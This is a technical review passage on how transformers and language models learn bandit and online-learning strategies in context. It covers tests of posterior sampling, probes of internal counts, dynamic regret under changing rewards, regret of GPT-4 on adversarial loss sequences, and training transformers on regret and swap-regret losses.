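In the two-arm example, B is the better arm with probability 16.0%. The next pull of B succeeds with probability 1/2. A success raises B's probability of being the better arm to 23.9% and a failure lowers it to 8.1%, so the average stays at 16.0%. If a network's probability of playing B tends to fall when outcomes are drawn from the network's own predictions, its current probability is too high according to those predictions. In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Christopher Holmes tested whether language models keep this average constant on prediction tasks and found systematic violations.

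### The tests and their results

Chen and colleagues tested the first property by changing histories in ways that preserve the sufficient statistic. Sorting puts the rounds in ascending order of reward, so the 20-round history would begin with its six failures, four on A and two on B, and end with its 14 successes. Reward replacement keeps the order of the arms but gives each pull a new reward, equal to the arm's average plus random noise that cancels out over that arm's pulls. It does not work for 0/1 rewards, because the new values would not be 0 or 1.

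Each test used 5,000 newly drawn bandits with one history each. For every arm $a$, the researchers computed the difference between the network's probabilities before and after the change. They used Hotelling's test, which extends the paired t-test to several quantities at once, to check whether the average difference is zero for all arms. This is more lenient than the property itself, because a network that raises B's probability for half of the histories and lowers it by the same amount for the other half would pass.

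The bandits had five arms with Gaussian or 0/1 rewards, or ten arms with rewards linear in two features. Histories ran to 500 rounds, or 200 in the linear case. Some histories came from another player and others from the network's own games. The networks were small, with four layers, four heads and token vectors of length 32.

The martingale test needs predicted rewards, which a DPT does not produce, so Chen and colleagues built two variants. DPT′ learns to predict the best arm and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next arm and reward in recorded runs of Thompson sampling, so it is algorithm distillation with an extra output. For each test, the network continued one fixed history 5,000 times, generating both arms and rewards. The researchers then compared its average final probabilities with its initial ones.

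The table shows how many tests rejected the property at the 5% level. The order-blind versions have no position vectors, let every token attend to every other, and average over the tokens at the end. The researchers tested these versions only on Gaussian bandits.

| Network | Sorting | Reward replacement | Martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 34 of 34 | 22 of 22 | not applicable |
| DPT′ | 34 of 34 | 22 of 22 | 80 of 80 |
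| GDPT | 34 of 34 | 22 of 22 | 78 of 80 |
| Order-blind DPT | passes by design | 12 of 12 | not applicable |
| Order-blind DPT′ | passes by design | 12 of 12 | 30 of 30 |

Sensitivity to order is therefore not the main cause of the violations. Yet GDPT's regret in Gaussian bandits stayed close to that of Thompson sampling, and its single choices were also close to Thompson sampling's when another player had collected the history.

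### How much the rejections show

With 5,000 pairs, the tests detect very small deviations. For five arms, an average difference of about 0.044 standard deviations is enough to reject the null hypothesis. If sorting typically moves a probability up or down by 0.05, an average shift of roughly 0.002 would be enough.

We can convert the p-values back to this scale. For DPT on Gaussian bandits, sorting histories of 50 random rounds gave a p-value of about $3\times10^{-112}$, which corresponds to an average difference of 0.32 standard deviations. The weakest rejection for DPT, in a linear bandit, corresponds to 0.08 standard deviations, and p-values below $10^{-300}$ correspond to more than 0.5. These shifts are not due to chance, but we can't tell from a p-value whether the standard deviation is 0.01 or 0.2.

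Total variation distance would show whether trained networks follow UCB or Thompson sampling. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of arms. Chen and colleagues plot this distance between their networks and Thompson sampling, but they give no numerical values and state only that it remains positive. Any finite network would have a positive distance from Thompson sampling, and so would a posterior sampler with a different prior.

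Both changes also produce histories unlike those in training. If the 20-round history were ordered at random, all six failures would come before all 14 successes once in 38,760 cases, and a fully sorted 500-round history essentially never occurs. The replacement noise is uniform between $-1$ and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for real rewards. An exact posterior sampler would still pass, but the training loss hardly constrains a network on such inputs. The rejections therefore rule out exact posterior sampling but don't show how far the networks depart from it in ordinary games.

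The DPT result also depends on an assumption about the rewards. A posterior sampler that was unsure of the noise variance would use the spread of the rewards, so replacing those rewards should change its choices. DPT's training bandits all had the same variance, so a perfect learner would treat it as known, but a DPT outputs only arms, so its reward model can't be observed. Chen and colleagues state this condition for DPT and argue that the variants meet it by construction because their reward outputs are Gaussian. But a Gaussian output restricts the prediction for the next reward, not how the network weighs past rewards. Sorting needs only the weaker assumption that an arm's reward distribution does not depend on earlier rounds.

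DPT′ would fail the martingale test even with perfect training, because its reward label always comes from the best arm. Among problems that fit the 20-round history and have B as the better arm, B's mean reward is about 0.75. A perfectly trained DPT′ that draws B for the next round would therefore generate a success about 75% of the time, although the posterior probability of success is 50%. B's chance of being the better arm would then rise to about 20% on average instead of staying at 16%.

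GDPT is a fairer test, since it learns the rewards of the arms that the sampler played. It came closest to passing on 0/1 rewards, when it continued histories from its own games. Of the 15 tests in this setting, 13 rejected, but the five that began from a 50-round history had p-values between 0.013 and 0.099. If we correct for running 15 tests by requiring a p-value below 0.003, only eight reject. In the Gaussian setting, the recorded choices and rewards may also follow different priors, because the true means are uniform between 0 and 1, while a Gaussian Thompson sampler normally assumes a normal prior.

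### Histories on which the rules disagree

These tests can show that a network is not a posterior sampler, but not which rule describes it best. For that, Wu and colleagues compare the network's policy $\pi$ with each candidate rule $\mu$ on a fixed set of histories $h_i$ with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$d(\pi,\mu)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_i),\mu(\cdot\mid h_i)\big),$$

where TV is total variation distance. Ordinary games are a poor source of such histories. After 300 successes in 400 pulls of A and 30 in 100 pulls of B, UCB1, Thompson sampling and the greedy rule all play A almost every time.

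The 20-round history separates the rules much better. UCB1 is at distance 1 from greedy and 0.84 from Thompson sampling, and Thompson sampling is at distance 0.16 from greedy. If every pair of candidates is at least $\Delta$ apart and the network is within $\epsilon$ of one of them, the triangle inequality puts it at least $\Delta-\epsilon$ from the others. That candidate is therefore the unique closest one whenever $\Delta>2\epsilon$. On the 20-round history alone, $\Delta=0.16$, so this guarantee applies only if the network is less than 0.08 from a rule. A network that plays B 30% of the time is closest to Thompson sampling, but at a distance of 0.14, so it may well follow a rule that isn't on the list.

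Wu and colleagues applied the method to a tool-selection task rather than a bandit. An agent has to identify one of four hidden targets. Before answering, it can call six tools that give noisy readings, each at a cost and within a budget. The exploration problem is similar to a bandit's, but the tool calls themselves earn no reward. The six-layer transformer learned from rewards alone under three of the four training signals. Under the fourth, it copied action probabilities computed by a Bayes-optimal planner.

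The two candidate rules that matter most here are full planning, which follows the Bayes-optimal policy, and the knowledge gradient, which values one more reading by how much it would improve an immediate answer and ignores any later calls. The researchers selected 1,024 histories on which the two rules clearly favor different actions, and counted how often each trained network's top choice agreed with either rule.

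| Training signal | Agrees with full planning | Agrees with knowledge gradient | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a correct final answer | 88.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| Reward for progress at each step, with no credit for later steps | 11.4% | 86.5% | 2.1% |
| Final reward plus step rewards that preserve the optimal policy | 87.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Copying the planner's probabilities | 93.4% | 4.3% | 2.3% |

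Without credit for later steps, training does not reward the network for planning beyond the next reading. Wu and colleagues then varied how much credit each choice received for later progress. Agreement with full planning rose from 6.9% with no such credit to 87.9% with full credit, while average return rose only from 0.711 to 0.750. At intermediate levels of credit, the closest match was a rule that plans two steps ahead. Fine-tuning a small language model on a text version of the task gave the same pattern.

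*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that changing the training objective made agents sensitive to risk and to situations in which they lack knowledge, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent maximizes only expected reward.

The method finds the closest rule on a list, so its answer depends on which rules are listed. The researchers also chose histories on which at least one pair of candidates disagreed strongly, but other pairs may be too close for the triangle argument. They therefore report distances and gaps without claiming that the theorem certifies them. Their comparison does provide an effect size, which the posterior-sampling tests lack. When they reordered the evidence without changing the posterior, the action probabilities of the network trained on final answers changed by 0.014 on average in total variation distance.

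### Reward-trained agents before transformers

In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks to maximise reward on bandits with two arms and 20 rounds, where the Bayes-optimal agent follows the Gittins index. They could not compare the networks with this agent by their action probabilities, because several policies can be optimal. Before the first pull, for example, both arms have the same index, so an agent may choose either. They therefore measured the difference in reward between the networks and the optimal agent, which was almost zero across ten training runs.

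Besides comparing rewards, they tested whether each agent could simulate the other. They trained a small network to translate one agent's internal states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states matched and led to equally good choices. Translating from the trained agent to the Bayes-optimal one worked very well, but the reverse was less accurate.

Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the trained agents store more than they need. The sequences "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" give a Bayesian predictor the same counts, but they can leave a recurrent network in two different states. A translator given only the counts therefore cannot determine which state to produce. The network can still choose correctly if its output is the same for both states, but Chen and colleagues found that such differences do affect the output of their transformers.

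A network can pass the translation test without using the information the translator recovers. Even untrained networks often had states that translated well, because the random dynamics of a large recurrent network give almost every history its own state, and a flexible translator can work out the counts from that state.

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) repeated the simulation test on a two-armed bandit. The agents earned close to the optimal reward, but their recurrent states differed from the minimal Bayesian states. Adding modules that predict future inputs brought the internal representation closer to the Bayesian states.

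### Counts and bonuses inside the network

Few studies have looked inside transformers trained on bandits. The most direct evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who trained a transformer to copy a UCB rule on four arms with 0/1 rewards and at most 16 pulls. The total variation distance between its action probabilities and the rule's was 0.009, compared with 0.49 for an untrained transformer. On histories of 32 pulls, twice the training length, the distance was about 0.019.

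They then froze the network and fitted a linear map from its internal representation to each arm's pull count and reward sum. The typical error was 0.6% of the spread of these numbers, compared with 100% for an untrained transformer. The linear map therefore avoids the problem that Mikulik and colleagues had with untrained networks. The decoded numbers also updated correctly when the researchers added a round, with an error of 0.8%.

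Two controls support the result. When the researchers shuffled the rewards between histories, the error rose to 74%. It did not reach 100% because the sequence of arms still reveals the pull counts. When they shuffled the target numbers instead, the error rose to 99%, so the map had not simply memorised its targets.

The network evidently stores the statistics that UCB needs, but the probe does not show whether it computes a bonus from them or reaches similar choices in another way. Networks can store similar evidence and still choose differently. In the same kind of probe on the tool-selection task, the networks trained on final answers and on step-by-step progress stored the posterior about equally well, with errors of 2.1% and 2.4%, yet they made opposite choices on most of the histories chosen to separate planning from the knowledge gradient.

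Related work on other tasks or models does not show whether bandit transformers follow UCB or Thompson sampling. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) found that the strategy of a transformer trained on planning tasks matched neither of the standard types of reinforcement learning, model-free and model-based. The network stored intermediate results in its memory tokens and retrieved them when it had to decide. A bandit transformer could likewise perform well with a method that is neither UCB nor Thompson sampling.

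Other studies use language models, which were trained on text rather than bandits. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found features inside Llama 3 70B that closely match temporal difference errors, the gaps between predicted and observed value that many learning algorithms use. By changing those features, they showed that the model uses them to estimate value. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, found that models playing a game of combining elements represent uncertainty in their earlier layers. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) studies how language models represent uncertainty in a bandit and steers their behaviour through their internal activations.

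The natural next experiment would be to apply an intervention like Demircan and colleagues' to a transformer trained to copy UCB1. In the two-arm example, raising the stored pull count of B from 4 to 16 while keeping its average at 0.50 should lower B's UCB1 score from 1.72 to 1.11, below A's 1.36. If the network computes the bonus from the stored count, it should switch from B to A.

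## Rewards that change or are set by an adversary

UCB1 tracks only each arm's pull count and average reward because it assumes the arms never change. If an arm improves after 5,000 rounds, its average understates its current expected reward, so the order of the rewards matters too. In the worst case, an adversary sets the rewards to hurt the learner. Researchers have studied transformers in both situations, but much of this work lets the learner see every arm's reward, including those it didn't pull, which removes the need to explore.

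### Benchmarks and feedback

When rewards change, we can compare the learner with the best arm of each round. If $\mu_{t,a}$ is the mean reward of arm $a$ in round $t$, the dynamic regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a\mu_{t,a}-\mathbb{E}[\mu_{t,a_t}]\Big).$$

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 in the first $T/2$ rounds and 0 in the last $T/2$, and arm B does the reverse. A learner that always plays A has no regret against the best fixed arm, since both arms have a total reward of $T/2$, but its dynamic regret is $T/2$.

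No learner can keep dynamic regret low if the rewards change without limit. For example, if a fair coin decides in every round which of two arms gives reward 1 while the other gives 0, every learner has an expected dynamic regret of 1/2 per round. Regret bounds therefore depend on how much the rewards change, measured either by the number $J$ of stretches with constant rewards or by the total variation $\Delta$, which is the sum over rounds of the largest change in any arm's mean reward from one round to the next.

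In the adversarial setting, the rewards need not follow any probability distribution. By convention, researchers work with losses instead of rewards. In each round the learner chooses probabilities $\pi_t$, and the environment sets a loss $\ell_t(a)$ for every arm, possibly after seeing $\pi_t$. Regret again uses the best fixed arm, now chosen in hindsight:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle\ell_t,\pi_t\rangle-\min_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a).$$

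A learner is no-regret if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$ on every sequence of bounded losses. Regret can be negative here because a learner that switches arms at the right times can have a lower total loss than any fixed arm.

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the arm it played, while under full-information feedback it sees the losses of all arms after each round. With full information, the learner never has to play an arm to learn about it, but it may still need to randomise so that an adversary cannot predict its choice.

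### Restarting when the rewards change

A learner that knows $\Delta$ can restart a standard bandit algorithm every $W$ rounds. In each block, the algorithm loses about $\sqrt W$ against the best fixed arm, plus at most about $W$ times the change within the block. Over the $T/W$ blocks, leaving out constants, this adds up to

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt W}+W\Delta.$$

The two terms are equal when $W=(T/\Delta)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With 10,000 rounds and $\Delta=1$, the learner should restart about every 464 rounds.

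MASTER, an algorithm that Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo published in 2021, reaches this rate without knowing $\Delta$. It runs copies of a base algorithm such as LinUCB on several time scales. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, it starts a new 16-round copy at each multiple of 16 with probability $\sqrt{16/1024}=1/8$. The shortest running copy chooses the arms, so new copies regularly re-explore arms that the long-running copy has stopped playing.

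MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests fails. One test compares the average reward of a finished copy with the lowest optimistic score so far in the block. These scores should be upper bounds on the best arm's reward, so an average well above the lowest score means that some arm has improved. The other test checks whether the optimistic scores exceed the actual rewards by too much on average, which happens when the arms have become worse.

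*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* proves that a transformer can approximate MASTER. The construction gives the network one copy of the history for each time scale, hides the rounds outside the scheduled windows, and keeps the shortest active window in each round. Feed-forward layers run the tests. One block of the network derives the random numbers MASTER needs to schedule its copies from the data. For simplicity, the proof uses a modified transformer that stops processing the sequence when a test fails, and only sketches the extension to a standard one.

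The resulting bound on dynamic regret, up to logarithmic factors, is

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{JT},\;\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\big\}$$

plus a training error like the one in Lin and colleagues' imitation bound. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds. If the means jump four times by 0.4, $J$ is 5 and the first expression gives 224. If they drift a little in every round, with a total variation of 1, the first expression is useless and the second gives 564. The learner sees only the rewards of the arms it plays, so this is a bandit result.

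### Conditions on the data and the network

The theorem requires at least $CT^3\ln T$ training games, for some constant $C$, and a network whose log-probabilities are within $T^{-3}$ of its target's for the training error to fall to order $\sqrt T$. For 200 rounds, this is about 40 million games if $C=1$. The feed-forward layers need a width of order $T\log T$ divided by the accuracy $T^{-3}$, or $T^4\log T$, which is about 12 billion units for 200 rounds.

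The requirement of $T^3$ games is not comparable to the $T^{6.5}$ in Lin and colleagues' result for LinUCB, because the new proof treats the complexity of the class of networks as a constant, even though the networks have to grow with $T$.

A more important gap is that the proof takes the theorem that a suitable network exists and applies it to the trained network. The training labels come from the base algorithm, which does not restart, and the paper itself lists linear dynamic regret for a transformer that imitates LinUCB. The labels therefore do not teach the network to restart, so the guarantee depends on the network learning to do so in some other way during training.

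The experiments use linear bandits with 32 features and 10 arms, and a GPT-2 transformer with 16 layers and 16 heads. In one setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1 except in two stretches of about 50 rounds, when they rise to between 3 and 4. If all arms rise together, as the description suggests, the best arm stays the same and the learner only has to avoid being misled by the jump. In the other setting, the reward is multiplied by $\cos(2\pi bt)$, so the best arm regularly becomes the worst. Training used $b=0.005$, 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02.

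In the first setting, and at $b=0.018$ in the second, the transformer matched or beat LinUCB, Thompson sampling and the MASTER versions of both. At $b=0.025$ it lost this advantage. The value 0.018 lies between two training values, while 0.025 gives a faster cycle than any in training. The network may therefore have learned to handle cycle lengths close to those in training rather than to detect change in general. The Thompson sampling baseline also used a noise variance of 0.3 instead of the true 2.25, which makes it settle on an arm too early.

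### Language models on adversarial losses

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested pretrained language models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each round, the prompt listed the payoff of every action in every earlier round, and the model answered with a probability for each action. The prompt asked the model to maximise its total reward but did not suggest a strategy. Most games had two actions and 25 rounds.

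GPT-4 was tested on losses between 0 and 10 that were drawn from uniform or Gaussian distributions, or that followed a straight line or a sine wave. On most of these sequences its regret appeared to grow sublinearly, and it was sometimes lower than that of two classical no-regret algorithms, follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) and follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL). FTRL chooses the policy with the lowest total past loss plus a penalty, while FTPL adds random noise to the total losses and plays the action with the lowest result. GPT-4 also often had lower regret than both algorithms in repeated games against copies of itself.

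How can 25 rounds show that regret is sublinear? Park and colleagues used two tests. The trend test looks at the average regret $R_t/t$ and counts how often it falls from one round to the next. If falls were no more likely than rises, the chance of at least $s$ falls in $T-1$ steps would be at most

$$\frac{1}{2^{T-1}}\sum_{k=s}^{T-1}\binom{T-1}{k}.$$

For 25 rounds, 17 decreases out of 24 give a p-value of 0.032. The regression test fits $\ln R_t=\beta_0\ln t+\beta_1$, and an estimate of $\beta_0$ below 1 suggests that $R_t$ grows sublinearly.

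Both tests can classify linear regret as sublinear. If $R_t=0.1t+\sqrt t$, regret is linear, but $R_t/t$ falls in every round and the fitted exponent over 25 rounds is about 0.6. The binomial formula also treats successive steps as independent, although each average includes all the rounds in the previous one. The p-value reported with the regression appears to test whether $\beta_0$ differs from 0 rather than from 1, because in one experiment GPT-3.5 Turbo has an exponent of 1.01 and a p-value of 0.0.

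Results were weaker in longer games. For games of 500 rounds, the researchers shortened the prompt by giving GPT-4o only the total loss of each action. Its regret exponent was 0.85 on uniform losses and 0.86 on Gaussian ones, compared with 0.60 and 0.64 for FTRL.

### Two sequences that defeat GPT-4

The classic way to defeat a naive learner is to alternate the losses. Follow-the-leader, which is FTRL without the penalty, plays the action with the lowest total loss. Suppose the losses are $(5,0)$ in round 1, then $(0,10)$, $(10,0)$, $(0,10)$ and so on. From round 2 on, the leader is always the action about to lose 10, so follow-the-leader loses 10 per round, while either fixed action loses about 5 per round on average. GPT-4 detected the alternation and had low regret. On a related sequence, which alternates for 100 or 200 rounds and then makes one action permanently bad, it had negative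 regret when given the full history. When given only the totals, it had much higher regret than FTRL and FTPL, because totals do not record the order of the losses.

Park and colleagues then made the pattern harder to predict. In their noisy alternating sequence, one action has a random loss between 9 and 10 in round $t$, the other has a loss of $\min(25/t,10)$, and the two swap roles every round. The losses are almost equal in the first few rounds, and the gap widens later. Over 25 rounds, a learner that always plays the action with the lower loss in the previous round has a total loss of about 237. The total is about 156 for the better fixed action and about 158 for playing each action with probability 1/2.

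The adaptive sequence responds to the learner. After the model states its probabilities, the action with the higher one gets a loss of 10 and the other gets 0. The learner pays $10\max_a\pi_t(a)$ in each round, while the two actions together cost $10T$, so the better one costs at most $5T$. Hence

$$R_T\;\ge\;10\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a\pi_t(a)-\tfrac12\Big).$$

A model that always puts 80% probability on its most likely action has regret of at least 3 per round. A model's regret can be sublinear only if its probabilities approach one half on average.

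In 20 runs on each sequence, neither test rejected linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. This does not show that regret was linear, but the same tests usually rejected linear regret on the earlier sequences.

Park and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the successes. Suppose a model learns from examples in which a person has hidden costs $z_a$, the text contains noisy observations $\ell_i$ of them, and the label is the action with the lowest $z_a$. This is like DPT's training with full information, so a perfect learner plays each action with the posterior probability that it is best. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and the prior has variance $1/\lambda$, then after $t$ observations with total $S_a$, the posterior of $z_a$ has mean $S_a/(t+\lambda)$ and variance $1/(t+\lambda)$. Multiplying by $t+\lambda$ shows that the learner plays the action with the lowest value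 of

$$S_a+\sqrt{t+\lambda}\;\epsilon_a,$$

where $\epsilon_a$ is standard normal noise. This is FTPL with noise that grows like $\sqrt t$, which has sublinear regret on every bounded sequence. The model would thus acquire a worst-case guarantee from training data with fixed hidden costs.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training data resemble this. The researchers fitted the noise levels to GPT-4's choices, and the formula then predicted its regret well on the random and trending sequences, but not on the two sequences where GPT-4 failed.

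### Training on regret itself

To correct the failures, Park and colleagues trained transformers directly on regret. Ideally, the network would minimise its largest regret over all bounded loss sequences, but finding the worst sequence at every training step is too hard. Their regret loss samples $N$ sequences instead. If $R^{(j)}$ is the network's regret on sequence $j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta,k,N)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N}h(R^{(j)})\,f(R^{(j)},k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(R^{(j)},k)}\right],$$

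where $h$ is a fixed function with non-negative values, such as the square, and $f$ gives higher regret more weight. With $f(R,k)=e^{kR}$, $k=1$ and regrets of 1, 2 and 5, the weighted average of the regrets is 4.79, compared with a plain average of 2.67. As $N$ and $k$ go to infinity, the loss approaches $h$ of the worst-case regret.

Training on the regret loss requires no action labels, and under full information it requires no policy gradient either. The losses the network receives next do not depend on which action it draws, so we can differentiate $\langle\ell_t,\pi_t\rangle$ directly. Under bandit feedback, what the network observes depends on the arm it draws, so this direct differentiation no longer works.

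The generalisation bound concerns the network $\hat\theta$ that minimises the regret loss on $N_T$ training samples, each of which contains $N$ loss sequences. For suitable $h$ and $f$, in the limit of infinite $N$ and $k$ and with high probability,

$$h\Big(\max_{\ell}R_T(\hat\theta)\Big)\le h\Big(\min_{\theta}\max_{\ell}R_T(\theta)\Big)+\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{d_\theta/N_T}\Big),$$

where $d_\theta$ is the dimension of the parameters and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case guarantee, whereas the imitation bounds average over a prior. It is useful if some setting of the weights has low worst-case regret.

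The limit of infinite $N$ is a strong assumption. With two actions and 25 rounds, each sequence contains 50 losses. If a worst sequence uses only extreme losses, a uniformly random sequence has only about one chance in $10^{50}$ of matching every one of them to within a tenth of the range. In practice, training therefore controls regret on typical sequences and on the worst of a moderate sample.

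### A single attention layer that learns FTRL

Park and colleagues worked out what one small model learns from the regret loss. The model is a single attention layer without softmax, trained with $N=1$ and $h(x)=x^2$, so the objective is the expected squared regret. Its output is a point in a ball of radius $\rho$ rather than a list of probabilities. The losses $\ell_t$ are independent draws from a distribution that is symmetric around zero and has covariance matrix $M$.

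If $S=\sum_t\ell_t$ is the total loss vector, the best fixed point in hindsight is $-\rho S/\|S\|$, and its total loss is $-\rho\|S\|$. The layer's output is a sum over past losses, and each contributes a term of the form

$$A\,\ell_i\ell_i^\top b+C\ell_i+c,$$

where the matrices $A$ and $C$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$ depend on the weights. A symmetry argument removes two of these terms. Flip the sign of every loss in the game. The regret from $C\ell_i$ and the benchmark $\rho\|S\|$ stay the same, while the regret from the other two terms changes sign. Since a sequence and its mirror image are equally likely, the two parts contribute separately to the expected squared regret. The part that changes sign can only add to it, so at the optimum it must be zero.

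What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i<t}\ell_t^\top C\ell_i+\rho\|S\|\Big)^2\Big],$$

a convex quadratic function of $C$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$C=-\rho\,M^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|\,\ell_1\ell_2^\top\big]\,M^{-1}.$$

The paper prints this matrix with an extra factor of 2, but working out the case of one-dimensional losses of $\pm1$ over two rounds gives $C=-\rho$, which matches the formula here.

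If the entries of the loss vectors are independent and identically distributed, $C$ equals $-\eta I$ for some $\eta>0$, so the layer outputs $-\eta$ times the total past loss. Projecting this output onto the ball gives exactly FTRL with the penalty $\|\pi\|^2/(2\eta)$. For standard Gaussian losses with $d$ actions, $\eta$ is of order $\rho/\sqrt{Td}$, as classical theory recommends. FTRL has sublinear regret on every bounded sequence, so the rule learned from random losses also has sublinear regret when an adversary chooses bounded losses.

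The global optimality result holds only for the small model, which has a single layer without softmax. For one layer with softmax attention, Park and colleagues prove only that FTRL is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The projection onto the ball happens after training, so the loss doesn't account for it. Neither theorem shows that gradient descent reaches these weights.

In experiments, both the single-layer and deeper transformers had regret comparable to FTRL's on random losses. They also matched FTRL on the two sequences where GPT-4 had failed, with lower regret than GPT-4. In repeated games, GPT-4 still had lower regret than the transformers.

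### Probabilities and swap regret

Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, put the softmax for action probabilities inside the training objective. Their theorem says that a single linear attention layer has a stationary point at which it plays

$$\pi_t=\text{softmax}\Big(-k\sum_{s<t}\ell_s\Big),$$

with $k$ of order $1/\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. This rule is FTRL with an entropy penalty, also called smoothed fictitious play. The proof uses symmetry to reduce the full gradient to the derivative of the expected squared regret with respect to $k$. This derivative is negative for very small $k$ and positive for somewhat larger $k$, so it must be zero in between.

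The result requires Gaussian losses and does not show that training converges to this point. Three training runs from random weights, with three actions and 20 rounds, still came close to the rule. The best-fitting $k$ was 0.45, and the average total variation distance between the network's probabilities and the rule's was 2.7%.

The paper also extends the method to swap regret, a stricter measure. It asks how much the learner would have saved by replacing each action with some other action whenever it played it:

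$$\max_{\sigma}\sum_{t}\sum_a\pi_t(a)\big[\ell_t(a)-\ell_t(\sigma(a))\big],$$

where $\sigma$ maps each action to its replacement. Suppose the losses of actions A, B and C are $(5,10,0)$ in odd rounds and $(10,0,10)$ in even ones, and the learner plays A in odd rounds and B in even ones. It loses 5 every two rounds. The best fixed action loses 10, so ordinary regret is negative. But replacing A with C would have saved the learner 5 every two rounds, so its swap regret grows linearly. The distinction matters in repeated games, where low swap regret for all players brings average play towards a correlated equilibrium. Low ordinary regret leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium.

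Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to achieve low swap regret with one ordinary no-regret learner per action. In each round, learner $i$ outputs probabilities $p_i$, and the algorithm finds a distribution $\pi$ that satisfies $\pi=\sum_i\pi_ip_i$. It samples an action from $\pi$ and gives learner $i$ the round's loss vector $\ell_t$ scaled by $\pi_i$. Because of this equation, the learners' losses add up to the algorithm's own, and its swap regret is at most the sum of their ordinary regrets.

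Park and Ozdaglar built a layer with one attention head per action, followed by a step that computes $\pi$. Their swap-regret loss has a stationary point at which every head implements smoothed fictitious play, so the layer carries out Blum and Mansour's algorithm. During training, however, the heads receive independent Gaussian inputs, while in play they receive the scaled losses $\pi_i\ell_t$. To correct for this, Park and Ozdaglar multiplied the learned step size by the number of actions. After 20 rounds of weighted rock–paper–scissors, the distance from a correlated equilibrium was 0.063 with the correction, 0.097 without it, 0.111 for uniform play and 0.062 for the classical algorithm.

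### Carrying a state instead of a history

All these transformers reread the whole history in every round, so their total computation grows at least with the square of the number of rounds. Classical rules need only a small state, such as each action's total loss. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer a few extra vectors that it updates after each round and carries into the next.

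They show how to run weighted majority in this way. The algorithm receives yes-or-no predictions from $n$ experts, keeps a weight $w_i$ for each, and predicts by weighted vote. After every round it multiplies the weights of the experts who were right by $e^\eta$. The construction stores all weights in one vector,

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ln w_i)\,u_i,$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, one for each expert. An attention head with query $z$ and keys $u_i$ gives expert $i$ the score $\ln w_i$, and softmax turns the scores into shares proportional to $w_i$. The head's output is therefore the weighted vote. To update the state, the network adds $\eta u_i$ for every expert who was right. Two layers with fixed weights suffice for any number of rounds if the heads that only look up tokens use hard attention. With ordinary softmax in those heads, the construction is accurate to any tolerance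 over a fixed horizon.

Anand and colleagues then trained a two-layer network to predict the outcomes, without telling it what to store, using four experts with accuracies between 0.3 and 0.9 and up to 200 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the network's regret was $-21$, compared with 5 for weighted majority and $-28$ for a Bayesian learner. Regret can be negative here because a vote can be more accurate than any single expert. A linear probe recovered each expert's record almost perfectly from the stored vector. The same network had a regret of 146 when it could store only one token from its vocabulary.

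The other construction runs Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the value only of the action taken. In a bandit, its rule reduces to

$$Q(a_t)\leftarrow Q(a_t)+\alpha\,(r_t-Q(a_t)),$$

which gives old rewards less and less weight and so adapts when an arm changes. Bandit feedback is enough for this update, but the exploration must come from elsewhere. In Anand and colleagues' tests on random environments with several states, their network reached 44% of the optimal return when a program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Tabular Q-learning reached 55% under the same conditions. Without the random actions, every learner did about as well as random play.

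### From full information to bandit feedback

The adversarial results mostly assume full information, as the table shows.

| Result | Rewards or losses | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that approximates MASTER | limited change | bandit |
| FTPL from Gaussian training data, Park and colleagues | adversarial | full or bandit |
| Regret loss and FTRL, Park and colleagues | adversarial | full |
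| Regret and swap-regret loss, Park and Ozdaglar | adversarial | full |
| Weighted majority, Anand and colleagues | adversarial | full |
| Q-learning, Anand and colleagues | random | chosen action only, exploration supplied |

A standard estimator connects the two kinds of feedback. After playing arm $a_t$, the learner estimates the loss of that arm as $\ell_t(a_t)/\pi_t(a_t)$ and the loss of every other arm as 0. If an arm has probability 0.2 and loss 6, its estimate is 30 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true loss of 6. The estimate has a large variance for arms that the learner rarely plays.

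Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 these estimates in place of the true losses, and its regret was comparable to that of the bandit versions of FTRL and FTPL. They also measured dynamic regret over 25 rounds. When the losses drifted gradually, GPT-4's dynamic regret was 12.6 under full information and 21.4 under bandit feedback, compared with 35 to 38 for FTRL and FTPL with restarts. When the losses flipped abruptly three times, its dynamic regret under bandit feedback was 35.9, about the same as the baselines', and the trend test gave a p-value of 0.42.

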